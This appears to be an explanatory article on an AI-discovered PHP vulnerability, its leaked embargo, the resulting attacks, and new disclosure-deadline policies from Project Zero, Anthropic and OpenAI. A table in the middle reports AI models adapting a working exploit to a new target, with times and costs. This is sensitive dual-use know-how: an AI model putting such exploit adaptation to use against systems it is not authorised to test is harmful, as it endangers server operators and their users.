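The secret lasted 70 days and came out two days before the planned release. A self-employed consultant who writes on Hacker News as petecooper was one of the first people to post the CVE numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he apologises and says his contact told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her. If so, people outside the circle had received the warning without being told about the embargo.

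The tools that open-source developers use make this mistake easy. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months earlier, points out that a private report on GitHub has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the finder and the maintainer have to agree on one themselves. A third person who later sees the report may never hear about that agreement.

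The numbers alone were of little use to attackers. But within hours a researcher posted what he claimed were full details and two working attacks. iTnews could not confirm that the attacks worked (*Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken*, 2026). Copies of Calif's video also circulated after the company deleted it.

Chainguard released the fix early on purpose. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the repaired program for more than six hours while most users had no fix. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that he had consulted several other researchers, released the fix to everyone, not only to customers, and told the group immediately. His decision is easier to defend if attackers already had the details, because waiting would then have delayed only the defenders. But a supplier that makes this decision alone also makes it for other suppliers'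 users, and other projects may now hesitate to give Chainguard early patches.

### Fewer break-ins than expected

The flaws caused widespread alarm. Japan's prime minister told people to update, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't patch to take their systems offline. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took sites down, and the Australian signals agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

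Three weeks later there had reportedly been millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. In some serious cases, attackers combined the PHP flaws with another flaw, known as Fragnesia or Dirty Frag, to gain kernel-level access (control of the operating system's core) on 25 servers apparently linked to the US government. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November that suspected Chinese hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government, and that a security firm had identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

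OpenAI had said that, as far as it knew, AI found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon said it had detected attempts to exploit them before their public announcement, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*. Both claims can be true if the attempts came in the day between the leak and the release, but the article doesn't give their dates.

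There were few break-ins partly because each target needed its own version of the attack. For *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, gave five models a working attack on one PHP setup and asked them to adapt it to another.

| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
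| GLM 5.3 (open) | Worked locally, failed on the target | More than 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Failed | More than 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Failed | More than 18 h | $120 |

Anyone can download the three open models, while the companies behind the other two control and monitor access to them. Hacktron suggests that this gap in ability may have limited the attacks, though it also thinks many criminals have easier ways to make money. The result comes from one target and apparently one attempt per model, so it is weak evidence of how often each would succeed. If it is roughly right, the protection will last only until open models catch up.

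The PHP case complicates the claim that attackers now need no time to exploit a patch. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability* that the time between a technical demonstration and its appearance in attack kits has fallen from a month or two to hours or days. Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws did begin within hours. But eight days after the release, a security firm watching criminal forums still saw no ready-made kit that worked everywhere, so Daniel's figure probably fits simpler flaws better.

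Users were slower than the attackers. On 19 November, 29 days after the release, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys. That may overstate the problem, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number, and most servers hide the number. Many of the exposed servers also ran versions the PHP team no longer supported, although it took the unusual step of publishing source fixes for three of those versions.

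### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a standard process for the next emergency of this size. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use the best AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start, so that a hosting company can test a temporary defence or a security vendor can write rules that block the attack.
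3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the patch.

How early an organisation is told about the flaw would depend on whom it protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each would receive only the information it needs to do its job, and the maintainers would have the final say. Everyone would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, somebody published a patch that revealed it, or a stalled fix was putting users at more risk.

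Projects tell people in stages because the chance of a leak grows quickly with the number who know. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure). With 20 organisations the chance of at least one leak is 18%, and with 200 it is 87%. A project that tells 20 in August and the other 180 two days before release will probably still have a leak, but most likely only a day or two before the planned release. This is roughly what happened with PHP, and the blocking rules that Cloudflare and others issued immediately may have slowed the attacks.

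OpenAI left several questions open, including how long the secrecy should last, how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair versions that no longer receive updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. OpenAI imagines a system that permanently scans the whole internet and either alerts a site's owner or repairs the site itself. Such a system could reach some of the servers still unpatched in November, but a repair sent through a security hole can break a hospital's website, and the owner couldn't easily tell the repair from an attack.

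The PHP team has since tried telling everyone at the same time. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) records that when the team learned of a weakness that affected only unusual setups, it published the CVE number and a workaround and left the repair for its next regular release. It also announced the hour of that release in advance. The release, on 19 November, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities in the newest version, some of which the PHP team considered as dangerous as PHP2Shell, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Disclosing a weakness this way leaves no secret to leak, but it works only when there is a workaround that doesn't show attackers how to exploit the weakness.

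### The new deadlines

Project Zero calls its new policy "Full X", where X is the number of days between reporting a flaw and publishing it. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. Project Zero will publish after X days whether or not the vendor has released a fix, without the extra 30 days that the previous policy allowed for installing patches.

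Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero gave three reasons. AI helps attackers find the same flaw during the embargo. It also helps them turn a patch into an attack, so withholding the details for another month can give users a false sense of security. Finally, her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

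The third reason probably explains why the policy sets a fixed date. Vendors didn't patch faster when Project Zero tried a fixed date in 2020, but having one greatly reduces the amount of correspondence needed.

Flaws that attackers are already using come under a separate Google policy. For other flaws, Project Zero may publish early if the vendor asks or if someone else has already published the details, and it may occasionally allow more time for hardware. It ignores severity when setting the deadline, because a serious flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. That is a good argument about how likely the harm is, but the deadline should also take into account how much harm the flaw could do.

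Anthropic does consider severity in the rules it announced on 16 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest, down from 90. If the vendor patches in time, Anthropic will wait another 30 days before it publishes the full details, down from 45. Vendors still get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical specification.

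OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2025. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software and does not commit to a strict publication date. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor has ignored the report. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that repairs may need closer collaboration and more time as models find more bugs and more complex ones.

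OpenAI and Project Zero both expected AI to find many more flaws, but they drew opposite conclusions. OpenAI was thinking about how long a repair takes, and Project Zero about how long a flaw stays secret. The PHP flaws were a bad case on both counts, because the repair took ten weeks and someone else found them within two weeks.

The next table shows when the details of a serious flaw become public under each rule, counting from the day of the report.

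| Rule | Vendor releases a fix on day 25 | Time to install before details appear | Vendor never fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's old 90+30 | Day 55 | 30 days | Day 90 |
| Full 90 | Day 90 | 65 days | Day 90 |
| Full 30 | Day 30 | 5 days | Day 30 |
| Anthropic from 2027 | Day 55 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No set date | – | No set date |

For a vendor that patches quickly, Full 90 is more generous than the policy it replaced. Full 30 is the strictest, because each day the vendor spends on the patch leaves one day less for people to install it. Anthropic's rule gives a vendor a strong reason to finish by day 30. If the vendor patches on day 29, the details stay private until day 59, but if it needs until day 31, the flaw is already public.

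The PHP repair would have missed both new limits. Under a strict 60-day rule, the details of Calif's attack would have appeared 11 days before the fix, and under a 30-day rule, 41 days before it. Anthropic could perhaps have used its exception for software that is hard to update. Project Zero has no such exception for software, so it would have had to publish or break its own rule. A defender of short deadlines could answer that the PHP developers had left the problem unsolved since 2024, when nobody was threatening to publish. Both points seem right, because a deadline in 2024 might well have forced a decision, but one that expired in September 2026 would have exposed millions of websites with no patch to install.

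### Whether maintainers can keep up

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a harsh deadline would make them fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more severe ones reported by others, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in over more than a year. That addresses the worry about a sudden change, but a vendor with one free engineer will still put a bug that is about to become public ahead of a more severe one.

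Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken 30 days or less to fix every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for Project Zero's reports, which are carefully prepared and concern serious flaws. But they also receive reports from everyone else, and the repair times don't measure how much of their free time the work took. If someone had reported a flaw to curl on 30 June, just before its month-long break, a 30-day deadline would have passed before anyone looked at it.

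PHP has more help than most volunteer projects, but its foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Between July and October they published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. When OpenAI announced the PHP flaws, it promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources. The PHP Foundation asked for steady funding instead, because AI finds flaws faster but doesn't replace experienced engineers.

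Anthropic's own backlog shows how hard it is to apply a short deadline. When it announced the new limits, it gave maintainers another 30 days for serious bugs that had already passed the old 90-day deadline. The new policy also exempts findings that no human has reviewed. By early November, those made up 63% of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, so if the proportions stay the same, most of its reports will have no deadline. The exemption is probably wise, because maintainers shouldn't have a deadline for a bug that may not exist.

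Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys accepted that the vendors' complaint was fair but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was more pessimistic and thought the profession was well past the point where patching faster could solve the problem. His company had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. If Bressers is right, a deadline mostly affects which bugs get fixed first.

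### A federal clearinghouse, and Google's published reports

Maintainers would have less to read if somebody merged duplicate reports first. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to do this for flaws that AI finds. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it came out of Executive Order 14409, and the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to take part. Gold Eagle checks their reports, removes duplicates and decides which flaws are most urgent, then passes them to vendors through VINCE, the online system that Carnegie Mellon's coordinators already use. People who find flaws in the traditional way should keep reporting to VINCE directly.

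It deals with software vulnerabilities, so it isn't the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave wanted. It could still reduce duplicated effort considerably, since part of its job is to stop several companies scanning the same code. One worry is that it will collect details of many unpatched flaws in one place, under a group of agencies that includes the military, which also hacks into computers. Companies also have a legal worry, because the 2015 law that protects them when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The commentary advised participants to seek protection in contracts if Congress let the law lapse.

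Google is trying to improve incoming reports by publishing good examples, which it hopes both people and AI agents will learn from. It will automatically publish reports to its main bounty programme that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted on 1 December 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after the reward, and finders can stay anonymous or suggest edits. Readers will see what an excellent report looks like, but the weak reports that fill maintainers' inboxes will stay private.

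### Who had a say

Project Zero and Anthropic didn't need anyone's approval for their new deadlines, because each deadline covers only the flaws that the organisation itself reports. Anyone can announce such a rule, as Rain Forest Puppy did in 2000. But because Project Zero and Anthropic found many bugs, they could make vendors reorganise around their deadlines. A company that hears from Project Zero several times a month has to plan for its deadline, while it can treat a stranger's as a one-off nuisance. The two organisations also had private evidence about rediscovery, which outsiders couldn't easily dispute.

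How much credit each deserves for the change is harder to judge, because they acted in the same month and for much the same reasons. If one had held back, the other would probably have gone ahead. The benefit also depends on vendors working faster. If every vendor met a 30-day limit, fixes would arrive roughly 22 days sooner than the 2021 average of 52 days. Each vendor that misses the limit reduces that benefit, because its users then face a published flaw with no fix.

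Vendors without powerful models of their own had some influence if they received enough of Project Zero's reports for Project Zero to consult them. Hutchins could only object afterwards. Neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions a nonprofit that shaped either policy. In the PHP case, petecooper had the clearest effect on the timetable of any outsider. Against his wishes, his post helped bring a worldwide release forward by a day.

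OpenAI's questions are still open to everyone, and a group without a model could help answer how long flaws should be kept secret. Gold Eagle has to recognise when two finders have reported the same flaw, so it will have the dates needed to measure rediscovery. If it published how many flaws had a second finder within 30, 60 and 90 days, without naming the software, anyone could check whether 30 days is the right limit. A group could request these figures by letter.
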